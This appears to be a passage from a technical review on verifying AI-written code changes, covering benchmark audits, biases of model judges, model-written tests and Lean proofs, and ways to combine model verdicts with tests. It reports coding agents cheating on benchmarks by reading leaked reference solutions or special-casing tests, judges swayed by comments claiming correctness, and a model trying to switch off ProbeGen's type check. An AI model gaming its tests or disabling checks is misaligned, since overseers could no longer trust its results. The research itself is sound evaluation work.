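Newer models do not follow a simple trend. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to audit 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. These are their results for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified:

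| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most violations involved looking up the reference solution, which the benchmark had left accessible, rather than special-casing the tests. The set-ups also differed between models, so the table does not isolate the effect of training. Fable 5.1's rate fell partly because it failed some tasks that Fable 5 had passed by cheating. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's rate was still 67%.

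### What sways a model judge

Model judges have a different weakness, because features that do not affect a program's behaviour can change their verdicts. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 correct and 200 wrong solutions to contest problems in each of five languages and altered only their comments, their variable names or some unused code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these verdicts on the Python programs:

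| Alteration | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 19% |
| Comment claiming that the code is correct | 83% | 35% |
| Random variable names | 73% | 31% |
| Comments describing a different task | 49% | 15% |

A claim of correctness also made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash accept more wrong programs. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not remove the problem. All these models are old, and current ones may be less affected by such claims.

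An agent's own account of its work can have the same effect. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to choose among 26 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task without running any code. The judge chose correctly for 42.8% of the tasks when it saw both the patch and the record of the agent's work, and for 37.6% when it saw only the patch. The record therefore helped, but it can also mislead. When the judge accepted one wrong patch, it gave the most weight to passages where the agent said that the fix worked and that the edge cases were handled.

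A model also judges a patch less reliably when it has just written it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate patches for SWE-bench tasks. When a model rated its own patches in a new conversation, it scored passing patches above failing ones 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it gave the rating in the message after the patch, and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same response. The ratings of wrong patches rose most. More reasoning did not consistently help, and telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself.

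Stated authorship did affect judgements in a different task. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models rate sets of constraints for stories. The models did not favour their own choices when there were no labels, but they gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. It is unclear whether this carries over to code.

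A model may score its own work highly because it is biased or because the work is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference by comparing a model's scores for its own answers with independent judgements of their quality.

### Defences and what they leave open

Hiding the tests is the most direct defence against special-casing. In the ImpossibleBench study, hiding them reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored normal performance, though some special-casing remained. Hidden tests can still have gaps, as the wrong SWE-bench patches show. They also stop being an independent check if a developer keeps using their results to choose or train agents, because this again favours errors that the tests miss.

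Keeping information hidden takes continued work. When Luo and colleagues repaired benchmarks, they found that blocking the route an agent had used could leave the same information available through another route. They had to run new agents on the repaired tasks to check that the leak was closed.

Tests written after the patch avoid part of this problem, because the agent that wrote the patch cannot have adapted to them. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an agent based on Claude wrote tests for 41 new contest problems, and its tests did better than those from five other methods. Tests for real projects are harder to write. Jain and colleagues found that, for most bugs, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated the top-ranked correct patches from the wrong ones. A few tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

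An example in *SWE Atlas* (2026) shows how a generated test can miss an obvious fault. GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes email, using messages that the program had already seen. For those messages, the function should return 0 and change nothing. When the researchers replaced the function with `return 0`, the test still passed. A test with unread messages would have caught the fault, because the real function marks them as read.

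New tests can also be too strict. In the SWE-ABS study, the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix, and the researchers had to correct them by hand. Existing tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because incomplete fixes can pass. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes using a language model to relax overly strict tests. Of the patches that had failed only those tests, 61% passed the relaxed versions. However, relaxing a test can let wrong patches through.

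A proof gives much stronger protection if the AI cannot change the theorem or the definitions of the two programs, as in Liao and colleagues' validator. A sound proof assistant will not accept a proof of a false theorem, no matter how many the AI tries. But the AI can still exploit anything the theorem leaves out. This is a particular risk for bug fixes, because someone has to write down exactly what the new program should do.

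A developer can protect a model judge by hiding the author's commentary from it. Raghavendra and colleagues showed their judges the bug description and the final patch, with a checklist or similar aid where the method used one, but not the record of the agent's work. However, the record can help the judge, as the fall from 42.8% to 37.6% in the R2E-Gym study shows. Comments inside the patch also remain unless the developer removes them, and variable names can still influence the judge.

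Using a judge from another model family avoids asking a model to assess its own work. Khullar and colleagues cite research in which models also favoured the output of related models. However, their results suggest that much of the benefit comes from starting a new conversation, which is cheaper. A judge from another family may also share the same weaknesses, since a comment claiming correctness swayed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If developers then train the author model on the second judge's scores, the training also rewards exploiting that judge's mistakes.

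## Can a model supply the evidence and leave the verdict to a tool?

A language model can search for evidence, such as a test, an input on which the two versions of a program differ, or a proof that they agree, and leave a compiler, test runner or proof assistant to accept or reject it. If the model writes a test that does not compile or a proof with a wrong step, the tool rejects it and the model can try again. A bad proposal wastes time and money, but a sound proof checker will not accept a proof of something false.

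The verdict a tool can reach depends on the kind of evidence the model supplies. A test can show only that a transformation is faulty, so the model has to find a proof to show that one is correct. Researchers have tried model-written tests on Java and Python programs, and model-written proofs on LLVM optimisations and programs for the Ethereum blockchain.

### Tests that a model writes and software runs

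In the study of 226 faulty refactorings, a model that reported a change of behaviour also had to write a test for JUnit, a widely used Java testing framework. For the Push Down Method fault in Eclipse, GPT-5.4's test contained this line:

```java
assertEquals(10, new C().m());
```

Gheyi and colleagues used software to compile and run each test on the code before and after the refactoring. They counted the answer as right only if the test passed on one version and failed on the other. Here `m` returns 10 before the refactoring and 20 afterwards.

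GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B each judged the 41 behaviour changes five times, which makes 205 answers per model. About one answer in ten was wrong:

| What went wrong | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the faulty change | 10 | 8 |
| Reported a compilation error instead | 4 | 0 |
| Wrote a test that did not compile | 5 | 7 |
| Wrote a test that showed no difference | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 23 |

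In 6 of GPT-5.4's errors and 15 of GPT-OSS-20B's, the model correctly reported a change of behaviour but its test failed to demonstrate it. These errors should be the easiest to repair, because the software has already detected the problem and could send the compiler's message or the test results back to the model. Gheyi and colleagues did not let the models retry with this feedback within a run. When a model accepts a faulty change, it writes no test for the software to run.

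A test can fail to show a difference because the model predicts the wrong result. If GPT-5.4 had expected `m` to return 15, its test would have failed on both versions and missed the fault. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) describes a method, ProbeGen, that avoids this problem by asking a model only for inputs that might make two programs behave differently. Software runs both programs on those inputs and compares the results. If the results match, the model sees them and suggests more inputs.

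Allamanis and Yin had language models write about 10,000 Python solutions to programming tasks. Their method, ProbeGen, then queried Gemini 2.0 Flash up to 21 times per solution to look for differences from a reference solution. For 43% of the solutions that passed the benchmark's own tests, ProbeGen found an input on which the solution and the reference gave different results, although many of these differences were unimportant.

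If a model searches for an input on which two programs differ and finds none, that is only weak evidence that the programs agree. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), models had to find inputs that made subtly incorrect solutions to 324 problems fail. The best models could solve nearly half of the problems themselves but found failing inputs for far fewer of the incorrect solutions, even when they could run code. Newer models are probably better at finding such inputs.

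### Real differences that do not matter

Running a test settles whether two versions behave differently in that test, but not whether the difference matters. GPT-5.4's two false alarms on correct refactorings, one a Push Down Field and the other a Rename Field, both came from tests that used reflection to access a field. A made-up example shows how such a test works:

```java
// Before: class A { int f = 1; }
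// After:  class A { int g = 1; }

A.class.getDeclaredField("f");   // throws an exception after the renaming
```

The reflective call finds the field in the old version and fails in the new one, so the difference is real and reproducible. However, Gheyi and colleagues meant their criterion to cover only what clients can observe through ordinary Java. Their 41 tests stay within that limit, but their prompt did not mention reflection.

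A tool could enforce the rule by refusing any test that uses Java's reflection library. Allamanis and Yin's definition similarly forbids a test input from inspecting a program's internals. Whether the rule is appropriate depends on the project. Some Java libraries use reflection to save objects as text, including their field names. In a program that relies on such a library, renaming a field can change the saved files.

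Other unimportant differences are harder to exclude with a fixed rule. ProbeGen found solutions that differed from the reference only when the number of students was negative, and others that returned the right list positions in a different order. In a case-insensitive word-counting task, two programs treated the Greek letter sigma differently because its lower-case form changes at the end of a word. Allamanis and Yin note that this difference might be irrelevant in a student exercise but important in software for several countries.

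Allamanis and Yin have Gemini decide whether a difference between two outputs is important, using a separate prompt that contains the task, the input and both outputs. This filter reduced the share of apparently wrong solutions from 43% to 24%. They then checked a sample of the differences the filter kept by hand and agreed that 77% of them were important, so the true share is probably about 19%.

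The filter also dismissed differences in programs that were wrong. ProbeGen missed faults caught by the benchmark's tests in 5.9% of all solutions with the filter, compared with 3.4% without it. A model therefore still makes part of the decision, but it answers a narrower question than a judge that reads both programs. The difference certainly exists, and a person can often decide whether it matters by looking at one input and two outputs.

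The model must also be unable to tamper with the checking software. ProbeGen checks that each input has the type the function expects. In one case, the model tried to switch off this check before producing its inputs. The attempt failed, but if it had worked, the model could have "disproved" equivalence with inputs the function was never meant to handle.

### How Trivet builds a proof

Liao and colleagues let a model contribute to both kinds of verdict. Their LLVM validator, Trivet, searches at the same time for a proof that the new code refines the old and for a counterexample. It stops as soon as Lean accepts either one, or after two hours.

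The search for a proof works as follows:

1. A script translates both versions into Lean and writes the theorem that the new version refines the old one.
2. The script lists the operations that could cause undefined behaviour or poison, such as a division by zero, and splits the proof into cases.
3. It completes the routine cases itself, such as those where the old code has outright undefined behaviour.
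4. In the remaining cases, it leaves holes for the model to fill. One is for a proof that both versions return the same value. Others are for proofs that the new code does not introduce undefined behaviour or poison.
5. GPT-5.5 fills the holes, using Lean's error messages to correct its attempts. It may add intermediate results of its own.
6. Lean's kernel checks the whole proof, and Trivet refuses it if it contains placeholders, extra axioms or changes to the theorem or the two programs.

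To find a counterexample, GPT-5.5 proposes only input values and, where necessary, the width of the numbers. A script then builds a proof that the two versions violate refinement on that input, and Lean checks the proof. GPT-5.5 has five attempts. It refuted one faulty optimisation with numbers only two and three bits wide. The old code returned 0, but the new code shifted a two-bit number by two places, which gives poison in LLVM.

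A simple optimisation shows how the work divides. For unsigned integers, the compiler may replace

`(x / y) * y <= x`

with "true". Division rounds down, so if `x` is 17 and `y` is 5, the left-hand side is 3 × 5 = 15. The proof has three cases:

- If `y` is 0 or poison, the division causes outright undefined behaviour, so the new code may do anything.
- If only `x` is poison, the old code returns poison, so the new code may return "true".
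- Otherwise, the old code returns an ordinary value, and the proof has to show that this value is always "true".

Only the last case needs an argument about numbers. Let *q* be the quotient and *r* the remainder, so that

*x* = *q* × *y* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < *y*.

Then *q* × *y* = *x* − *r*, which is at most *x*. Because *x* fits in the available bits, *q* × *y* does too, so the multiplication cannot wrap around and the comparison is true. The argument works for numbers of any width.

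Alive2 ran for two hours on the 32-bit version without reaching a verdict, while Trivet proved it in 339 seconds. Alive2's solver works with individual bits, which hides the simple relation between quotient and remainder. GPT-5.5 can use that relation directly, and Lean checks that it does so correctly.

For a loop, the model also has to find an invariant. One optimisation replaces a loop of repeated subtractions with a single division. In Python notation, it looks like this:

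```python
# Before
x, q = n // a, 0
while x >= b:
    x, q = x - b, q + 1
return q

# After
return n // (a * b)
```

The code assumes that `a * b` is not zero and does not overflow. GPT-5.5 proposed this invariant, in which ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

*q* + ⌊*x* / *b*⌋ = ⌊*n* / (*a* × *b*)⌋.

The first term counts the subtractions so far, and the second counts those still to come. With *n* = 47, *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, *x* starts at 23, and the sum is 0 + 4. After one pass it is 1 + 3, and at the end it is 4 + 0, which equals 47 divided by 10, rounded down.

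Lean accepts the proof only if the invariant equation holds before the loop, still holds after each pass and gives the right result at the end. If the model left out the second term, for example, the equation would be false before the loop, where it would reduce to 0 = 4.

### Trivet compared with Alive2

Of the 148 optimisations in the study, Trivet proved all 74 correct ones and refuted 73 of the 74 faulty ones. The table shows the 120 optimisations without loops. "Any width" means the theorem covers every permitted number width.

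| Optimisations | Alive2: decided | Alive2: median time | Trivet: decided | Trivet: median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, fixed width, easy for Alive2 | 15 of 15 | under 1 s | 15 of 15 | 463 s |
| Correct, fixed width, hard for Alive2 | 5 of 15 | 941 s | 15 of 15 | 492 s |
| Faulty, fixed width | 29 of 30 | 0.1 s | 30 of 30 | 46 s |
| Correct, any width | not supported | – | 30 of 30 | 614 s |
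| Faulty, any width | not supported | – | 30 of 30 | 56 s |

Liao and colleagues chose half of the correct fixed-width optimisations because they were hard for Alive2 to finish within its usual ten-second limit, so the comparison does not show how often Alive2 fails on typical optimisations. On the easy half, Alive2 was hundreds of times faster than Trivet, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first and use Trivet for the cases Alive2 cannot finish.

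Trivet also proved all 14 correct optimisations with loops, typically in 25 to 30 minutes each. Its proofs cover any number of passes through the loop. However, it handles only loops with a particular simple structure, and the optimised version must not contain a loop.

The one undecided case was a faulty optimisation that replaces repeated addition with multiplication:

```text
old:  start at 0 and add x, n times
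new:  x * n
```

The old and new code agree for all ordinary numbers. But if *n* is 0 and *x* is poison, the old code never uses *x* and returns 0, while the new code returns poison. GPT-5.5 did not find this input in five attempts, and Trivet gave no verdict. A model judge that overlooked the same input might well have accepted the optimisation.

Trivet's script makes the model's task much easier. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to write complete proofs without the prepared outline, it solved 26 fewer cases. For correct optimisations without loops that it solved both with and without the outline, the outline cut the average cost from $13.23 to $1.47 and the time from 51 minutes to 12. For the counterexamples, the average cost fell from $3.15 to $0.08.

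Even at $1.47, a proof costs about 100 times as much as a verdict from GPT-5.4, with reasoning, on a small Java refactoring. The proof is much stronger evidence. A compiler developer needs to prove an optimisation only once, and the compiler may then apply it millions of times. The price is harder to justify for a refactoring that a developer makes once, even if a suitable description of Java were available.

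### Proofs for programs on Ethereum

An expensive proof may be worthwhile for Ethereum programs, called smart contracts, because they can control large sums of money and nobody can change their code once it is installed. Developers usually write contracts in Solidity and compile them into bytecode, the low-level instructions that Ethereum's virtual machine runs. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had AI agents prove that the bytecode of real contracts refines a readable specification.

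The specification takes the place of the old program. Solidity code would be an awkward standard because its meaning depends on the compiler version. For example, additions that overflowed wrapped around silently before version 0.8, but later versions stop with an error by default. The researchers therefore designed a specification language, Stele, in which the writer of a specification must state what happens on overflow.

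A script drafts a specification for a Solidity contract. An agent completes the draft and compares it with the bytecode on at least a thousand random test cases. Another script outlines the proof, an agent running GPT-6 Astra fills in the missing parts, and Lean checks the result.

The agents completed proofs for 35 contracts. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou measured the cost in detail for nine, including these five:

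| Contract | Lines of proof | Human messages | Tokens (millions) | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attester, an example program | 19,879 | 2 | 91 | 6 h | 4 min |
| Morpho Blue, for loans | 84,090 | 1 | 303 | 14 h | 16 min |
| Safe, a wallet | 58,986 | 2 | 302 | 18 h | 11 min |
| Uniswap v3 pool, for trading | 162,053 | 1 | 677 | 30 h | 46 min |
| MetaMorpho, for investing | 199,933 | 5 | 722 | 35 h | 15 min |

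The human messages include the initial instructions, so the agents proved Morpho Blue and the Uniswap pool without further help. Scripts generated about half of the lines of proof. Writing the specifications took another one to five hours for each of the seven contracts where the researchers measured it.

The nine proofs used about 3.9 billion tokens. About 97% of these were cached input, which is text the model had already processed and which providers usually charge less for. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou used two subscriptions at $200 a month each and finished the evaluation within one month. That averages about $44 per measured contract, but it is not a price per proof, and paying by the token could cost much more.

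Later proofs for the same contract can take less time. The original proof for Safe took 18 hours, but after each of four small changes to the source code, an agent repaired it in 39 to 101 minutes. Repairing it after a change in how strongly the compiler optimised the code took 28 minutes. Switching to the compiler's other method of generating code rearranged most of the bytecode, so that repair took 11 hours and 14 human messages.

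### What a checker cannot decide

A valid proof can still be misleading if the description of the language is wrong. A bug in the researchers' description of Ethereum's virtual machine blocked the proofs for both Safe and Attester: reading 264 bytes or more from memory returned no data. The bug was noticed because the specification and the bytecode no longer matched. An error that affected both in the same way could have gone unnoticed.

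The Ethereum proofs also rely on more software than Trivet's. Some of their calculations are too large for Lean's kernel, so Lean compiles and runs them outside the kernel and accepts the results as axioms. A bug in Lean's compiler could therefore make Lean accept a false result. Trivet would reject such a proof because it allows only Lean's standard axioms.

People also have to check what the theorem covers. For the lending contract Comet, an agent found that the bytecode and the specification differed if a call started with a very large amount of gas, the fee that pays for computation on Ethereum. The researchers added a condition that excludes amounts above 8.9 × 10¹⁵. The condition is harmless because all the calls in one block of transactions together can use less than 10⁹. But an agent that is stuck has a reason to ask for such conditions, and a person who approves one carelessly could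 exclude a case that matters. Four of the nine theorems have conditions of this sort.

A theorem can also leave out results that users care about. The Ethereum proofs do not compare events, the records that a contract writes for outside programs to read, so bytecode that failed to record a payment could still pass. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in chip design, where a model's tests, proofs or repairs can pass every available check without capturing everything the designers intended.

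When a specification and the bytecode disagree, someone has to decide which one is wrong. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou found that one contract's bytecode accepted some malformed requests that the specification rejected, and they changed the specification to match. In two other cases, a compiler bug could leave old data behind when a contract replaced a list. There they kept the specification and switched to a compiler version without the bug. If they had written the buggy behaviour into the specification instead, a proof of the faulty bytecode might have succeeded.

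## When does a model's verdict help as a filter or a second vote?

A model's verdict can be useful alongside an executable check, even when no test or proof supports the verdict. Its usefulness depends on which check comes first and whether the two miss the same faults. If the model reviews changes that the tools have already passed, it can catch faults they missed, but it also raises false alarms. Using the model first to decide which changes to test saves testing time, but any faulty change it accepts goes through untested.

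### Three ways to combine the checks

A team can run its tools first, compiling each change and running fast tests, then ask a model only about the changes that pass. This reduces false acceptances, because the model may catch a fault that the tests missed. It also increases false alarms, and a fault that both the tests and the model miss still gets through.

If the model goes first, it reads every change, and the team runs the resource-intensive executable check only on the changes the model flags. That check can clear the model's false alarms, but nobody rechecks the changes the model accepted, so the combination cannot catch more faults than the model alone.

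A team can also add the two scores to choose the best of several patches. This helps when only one of the checks overrates a wrong patch, but if both do, the wrong patch still ranks first.

Running a compiler before the model can change which model is worth using. Over five runs on the 226 faulty refactorings that Gheyi and colleagues collected, GPT-5.4 caught an average of 94.2% and GPT-OSS-20B 78.4%. Programs that did not compile accounted for 46 of GPT-5.4's 66 errors and 221 of GPT-OSS-20B's 244. If javac had rejected those programs first, the averages would have been 98.2% and 98.0%, so the small model would have caught faults almost as well as the large one, though with more false alarms.

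Gheyi and colleagues also suggest asking a cheap model first and passing only uncertain cases to a stronger one. As in any arrangement where a model goes first, faulty changes that it accepts can miss further checking. GPT-OSS-20B accepted a faulty change in 124 of its 1,130 answers, and the stronger model would have received only the ones flagged as uncertain.

### An illustrative batch of 10,000 changes

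Suppose a team has 10,000 changes, 2% of them faulty, and a model with 93.8% recall and a 4% false-alarm rate. These rates are roughly GPT-5.4's, although they come from experiments with different settings. The model catches about 188 of the 200 faulty changes and misses 12. It also flags 392 of the 9,800 correct ones, so only about a third of its 580 flags are right. If 20% of the changes were faulty, 85% of the flags would be right.

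Now add a test suite that catches 90% of faulty changes and never raises a false alarm. If the model and the tests miss faults independently, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Changes tested | Faults missed (of 200) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 0 | 12 | 392 |
| Tests only | 10,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Model first, then tests on what it flags | 580 | 31 | 0 |
| Tests first, then the model on what passes | 10,000 | 1 | 392 |

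If the model runs first and the tests run only on the changes it flags, the tests confirm 169 of the 188 faults it flagged and clear all 392 false alarms. But they wrongly clear the other 19 faults, and they never run on the 12 faults the model accepted. The team misses 31 faults in total, more than with either check alone. If the suite takes ten minutes, though, testing takes 97 hours instead of 1,667.

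When the tests run first, 20 faulty changes pass them, and the model catches about 19 of these. The 392 false alarms remain, and someone has to look into them.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If the model misses a share *m* of the faults and the tests miss a share *t*, then

- tests first misses *m* × *t*;
- model first misses *m* + *t* − *m* × *t*.

A subtle fault may well escape both the tests and the model. In the worst case for the second vote, the tests also miss all 12 faults that the model misses. Running the tests first then lets 12 faults through, up from 1. Running the model first lets 20 through, down from 31, because the two sets of missed faults overlap.

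A team that runs the model before the tests can estimate how many faulty changes the model accepts by testing a random sample of the accepted changes. The sample has to be large, because only 12 of the 9,420 accepted changes are faulty and a sample of 1,000 would contain about one of them on average.

### Asking the same model again

GPT-5.4 gave a wrong answer for about 6% of the 226 bugs in each run. If its errors had been independent between runs, the expected number of bugs it got wrong in all five would have been

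226 × 0.06⁵ ≈ 0.0002.

The actual number was six. Those six bugs account for 30 of its 66 errors.

Some of these errors were wrong reasons for a correct rejection, but counting only false acceptances gives a similar result. GPT-5.4 accepted a faulty change in 26 answers, or 2.3%. If its errors were independent, it would almost certainly not have accepted the same faulty change five times. It accepted at least two faulty changes five times each, a renamed method and the call to `byteValue()` on a plain `int`.

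The calculation fails because the bugs are not equally difficult. GPT-5.4 gets most of them right nearly every time and a few wrong nearly every time. Voting corrects occasional slips but not a rule that the model consistently misreads, so it barely raised the score. A compiler helps much more here, because five of the six bugs are compilation errors that one run of javac would have caught.

### Asking a different model

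Different models made fairly different mistakes on the same bugs. In their first runs, GPT-OSS-20B got 44 bugs wrong, GPT-5.4 got 14 wrong and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 12 wrong. Gheyi and colleagues counted the bugs that each pair of models both got wrong, and these counts can be compared with what independent errors would produce:

| Pair of models | Both wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
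| GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0.7 |

None of the six bugs that GPT-5.4 always got wrong were among the 16 that GPT-OSS-20B always got wrong. This is consistent with the two models making nearly independent errors, though the numbers are small.

By the same counts, a majority vote among the three models would be right on either 219 or 221 bugs, depending on whether there was a bug that all three got wrong. That is better than a majority vote over repeated runs of GPT-5.4, which was right on 214, even though one of the three models, GPT-OSS-20B, is much weaker.

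Models from different companies do share some weaknesses, such as being swayed by a comment claiming that the code is correct.

If a team rejects a change whenever either of two models objects, it catches more faults but gets false alarms from both. If the false alarms are independent, rates of 4% and 14% combine to about 17%. Rejecting a change only when both models object would remove most of those false alarms, but would let through every fault that either model accepts.

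### Simple tools before a model at Meta

Meta used rules to improve a weak language-model judge. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plants privacy faults in Android apps and writes tests to catch them. The language model that plants the faults, Llama 3.1 70B, sometimes produces equivalent mutants, which always behave like the original code. The system uses a second prompt to the same model to check for equivalent mutants so that it can discard them.

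The researchers compared the judge's answers with their own assessments of mutants from four apps and devices. They counted "unsure" as "equivalent".

| Method | Equivalent mutants recognised | Equivalent mutants missed | Other mutants wrongly called equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 65 | 72 | 17 |
| Plus a check for identical code | 161 | 72 | 17 |
| Plus removal of added comments | 183 | 8 | 9 |

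The share of equivalent mutants recognised rose from 47% to 69% and then to 96%. The first increase came from adding 96 mutants with code identical to the original, which a text comparison recognises without a model. The judge still missed the same number of equivalent mutants as before, so its judgement had not improved.

Removing comments made a real difference because, in many mutants, the only change was a comment describing a fault, for example that the code no longer checked whether a user was inactive. These comments misled the judge. Once software removes them, the mutant is identical to the original, so the judge does not need to see it. Foster and colleagues say that the final figures mainly reflect how easy the mutants are, not how well the model recognises equivalence.

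The judge's errors do little harm in this system. If it wrongly discards a useful mutant, Meta loses a possible test. If it keeps an equivalent one, the system wastes some computing time trying to catch it. Neither error puts faulty code into an app, and software runs each new test before an engineer sees it. The same errors would be much more dangerous in a filter that approved changes to the apps.

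### Combining scores to choose a patch

In the R2E-Gym study, Jain and colleagues combined a model's scores with test results to choose among 26 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task:

| How to choose the patch | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No choice, one attempt | 34.4% |
| Model's score | 42.8% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Both | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

The model reads the attempt and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A patch's test score is the number of generated tests it passes, provided that it also does as well as any remaining patch on the project's existing tests. The combined score is

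test score + model score,

but only patches with the *n* highest model scores stay in the running.

Each passed test is worth a whole point, so the model's score can never outweigh a test. If two patches each pass 55 tests and the model scores them 0.9 and 0.2, the patch with 0.9 wins. But a patch that passes 56 tests beats both, unless the model has already excluded it.

Most of the benefit seems to come from breaking ties. Many generated tests give the same result for correct and wrong patches, so several patches often share the top test score. The combination still solved 49.8% of tasks without the rule that excludes patches with low model scores. The rule added 1.2 percentage points, probably because it removed some wrong patches that would have ranked highest on misleading tests. It can also remove the only correct patch, whatever that patch's test score.

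Tests may add less when the judge is stronger. Shum and colleagues used their judge, SWE-RM, to choose among 32 attempts without running any tests. This raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for one agent and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a stronger one. An agent trained with SWE-RM solved 3 percentage points more tasks than one trained on test results alone. However, SWE-RM still depended on tests, because the researchers had run them to label the attempts it was trained on.

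Raghavendra and colleagues also found a model judge slightly better than generated tests at choosing patches, by 37.1% to 33.6% for one agent and 50.2% to 49.0% for another. Their checklists did better than both. To see what the checklists add to the benchmark's own tests, they sampled 100 tasks and looked at patches that passed those tests but scored below 0.7 out of 1 on the checklist. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed checklist items as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case, and the other 46% as redundant, too specific or otherwise misguided. Since GPT-5 had also graded the patches against the checklists, this is only weak evidence that the objections were right.

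### Making the filter cheaper

Using a model to filter patches before testing can itself take a lot of compute. In a common workflow, a model reads the full record of 16 attempts and discards half, software then tests the rest, and the model's scores help decide the final choice. For the agent DeepSWE-Preview, the first reading takes about 850,000 tokens per task, as many as the agent used to make the attempts.

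*LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces that first reading with a calculation on the agent's hidden states, the lists of numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. It stores these numbers for 1,383 successful and 1,383 unsuccessful attempts at other tasks. It then favours new attempts whose numbers are closer to those of past successes, combining this measure with a simple trained scorer.

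LatentSift reduced the tokens used for checking, including those for writing tests, by 49% to 62% across three agents. The share of tasks solved stayed at 54.2% for one agent and rose slightly for the other two, from 59.3% to 60.1% and from 46.6% to 47.7%.

The final score does not show how many correct patches the filter discards. Han and colleagues therefore measured how often at least one correct attempt survived the filter, using only tasks that had one to begin with. For DeepSWE-Preview, this happened on 97.7% of tasks with LatentSift, 97.4% with the model that reads every attempt, and 93.2% with a filter that discards half the attempts at random. Random filtering scores this high because many tasks have several correct attempts.

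For another agent, R2EGym-32B, LatentSift kept a correct attempt for only 92.1% of these tasks, so no later check could find one for the remaining nearly 8%. Keeping the attempts with the fewest steps did slightly better, at 92.4%, but this rule reached only 95.3% on DeepSWE-Preview. A team should therefore compare any learned filter with a trivial rule on its own data. LatentSift also needs access to the agent's hidden states, which companies do not normally provide for closed models.

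### Filters that cannot approve a faulty circuit

In chip design, a filter can guide a solver without being able to accept anything itself. To check that two circuits behave alike, engineers often use SAT sweeping, which *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) describes. It works as follows:

1. Software simulates the circuits on random inputs and notes which internal points always have the same value.
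2. A SAT solver, which decides whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be satisfied, checks whether the points in each suspected match always agree.
3. If the solver finds an input on which they differ, the software simulates that input too and drops every match that it rules out.
4. Proven matches simplify the circuits, which makes it easier to prove that their outputs agree.

The simulation is often wrong about a match, but it only proposes matches, and the solver decides.

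*ReVEAL* (2025) uses a neural network in a similar role. Optimised multiplier circuits are hard to check because designers can build them in many ways. The network guesses which design a circuit is based on, and the software selects a verified template of that design. A SAT-based check then compares the circuit with the template.

If the network in ReVEAL picks the wrong template, the solver compares the circuit with a differently built multiplier, which may take much longer or end without a verdict. The wrong choice cannot make a faulty circuit pass, because every correct template gives the same product for the same inputs. The network only influences how the check proceeds, whereas a model that decides which changes to test can let faults through by skipping the check.

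### Porting a JavaScript engine to Rust

In February 2026, the web browser project Ladybird used both model reviews and executable checks when it replaced part of its JavaScript engine, LibJS, with a translation from C++ to Rust. That part turns a web page's JavaScript into bytecode, the instructions that the engine runs. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes directing the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts. The port took about two weeks and produced some 25,000 lines of Rust. Kling estimates that it would have taken several months by hand.

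After the first translation, Kling repeatedly asked different models to look for mistakes and bad patterns in the code. The final requirement was an executable check that the Rust and C++ versions produced byte-for-byte identical bytecode for the same JavaScript. They did so on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script. Ladybird then switched the Rust version on by default on all platforms.

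Comparing bytecode is a stronger check than comparing a test's final result, because identical bytecode means the engine would run the same instructions even in parts of a script that the test never reaches. But the comparison covers only the scripts that someone has tried, and a model reading the Rust code can notice a fault that would appear only with some other script. Kling does not report how many faults the model reviews found, so their contribution beyond the comparison is unknown.

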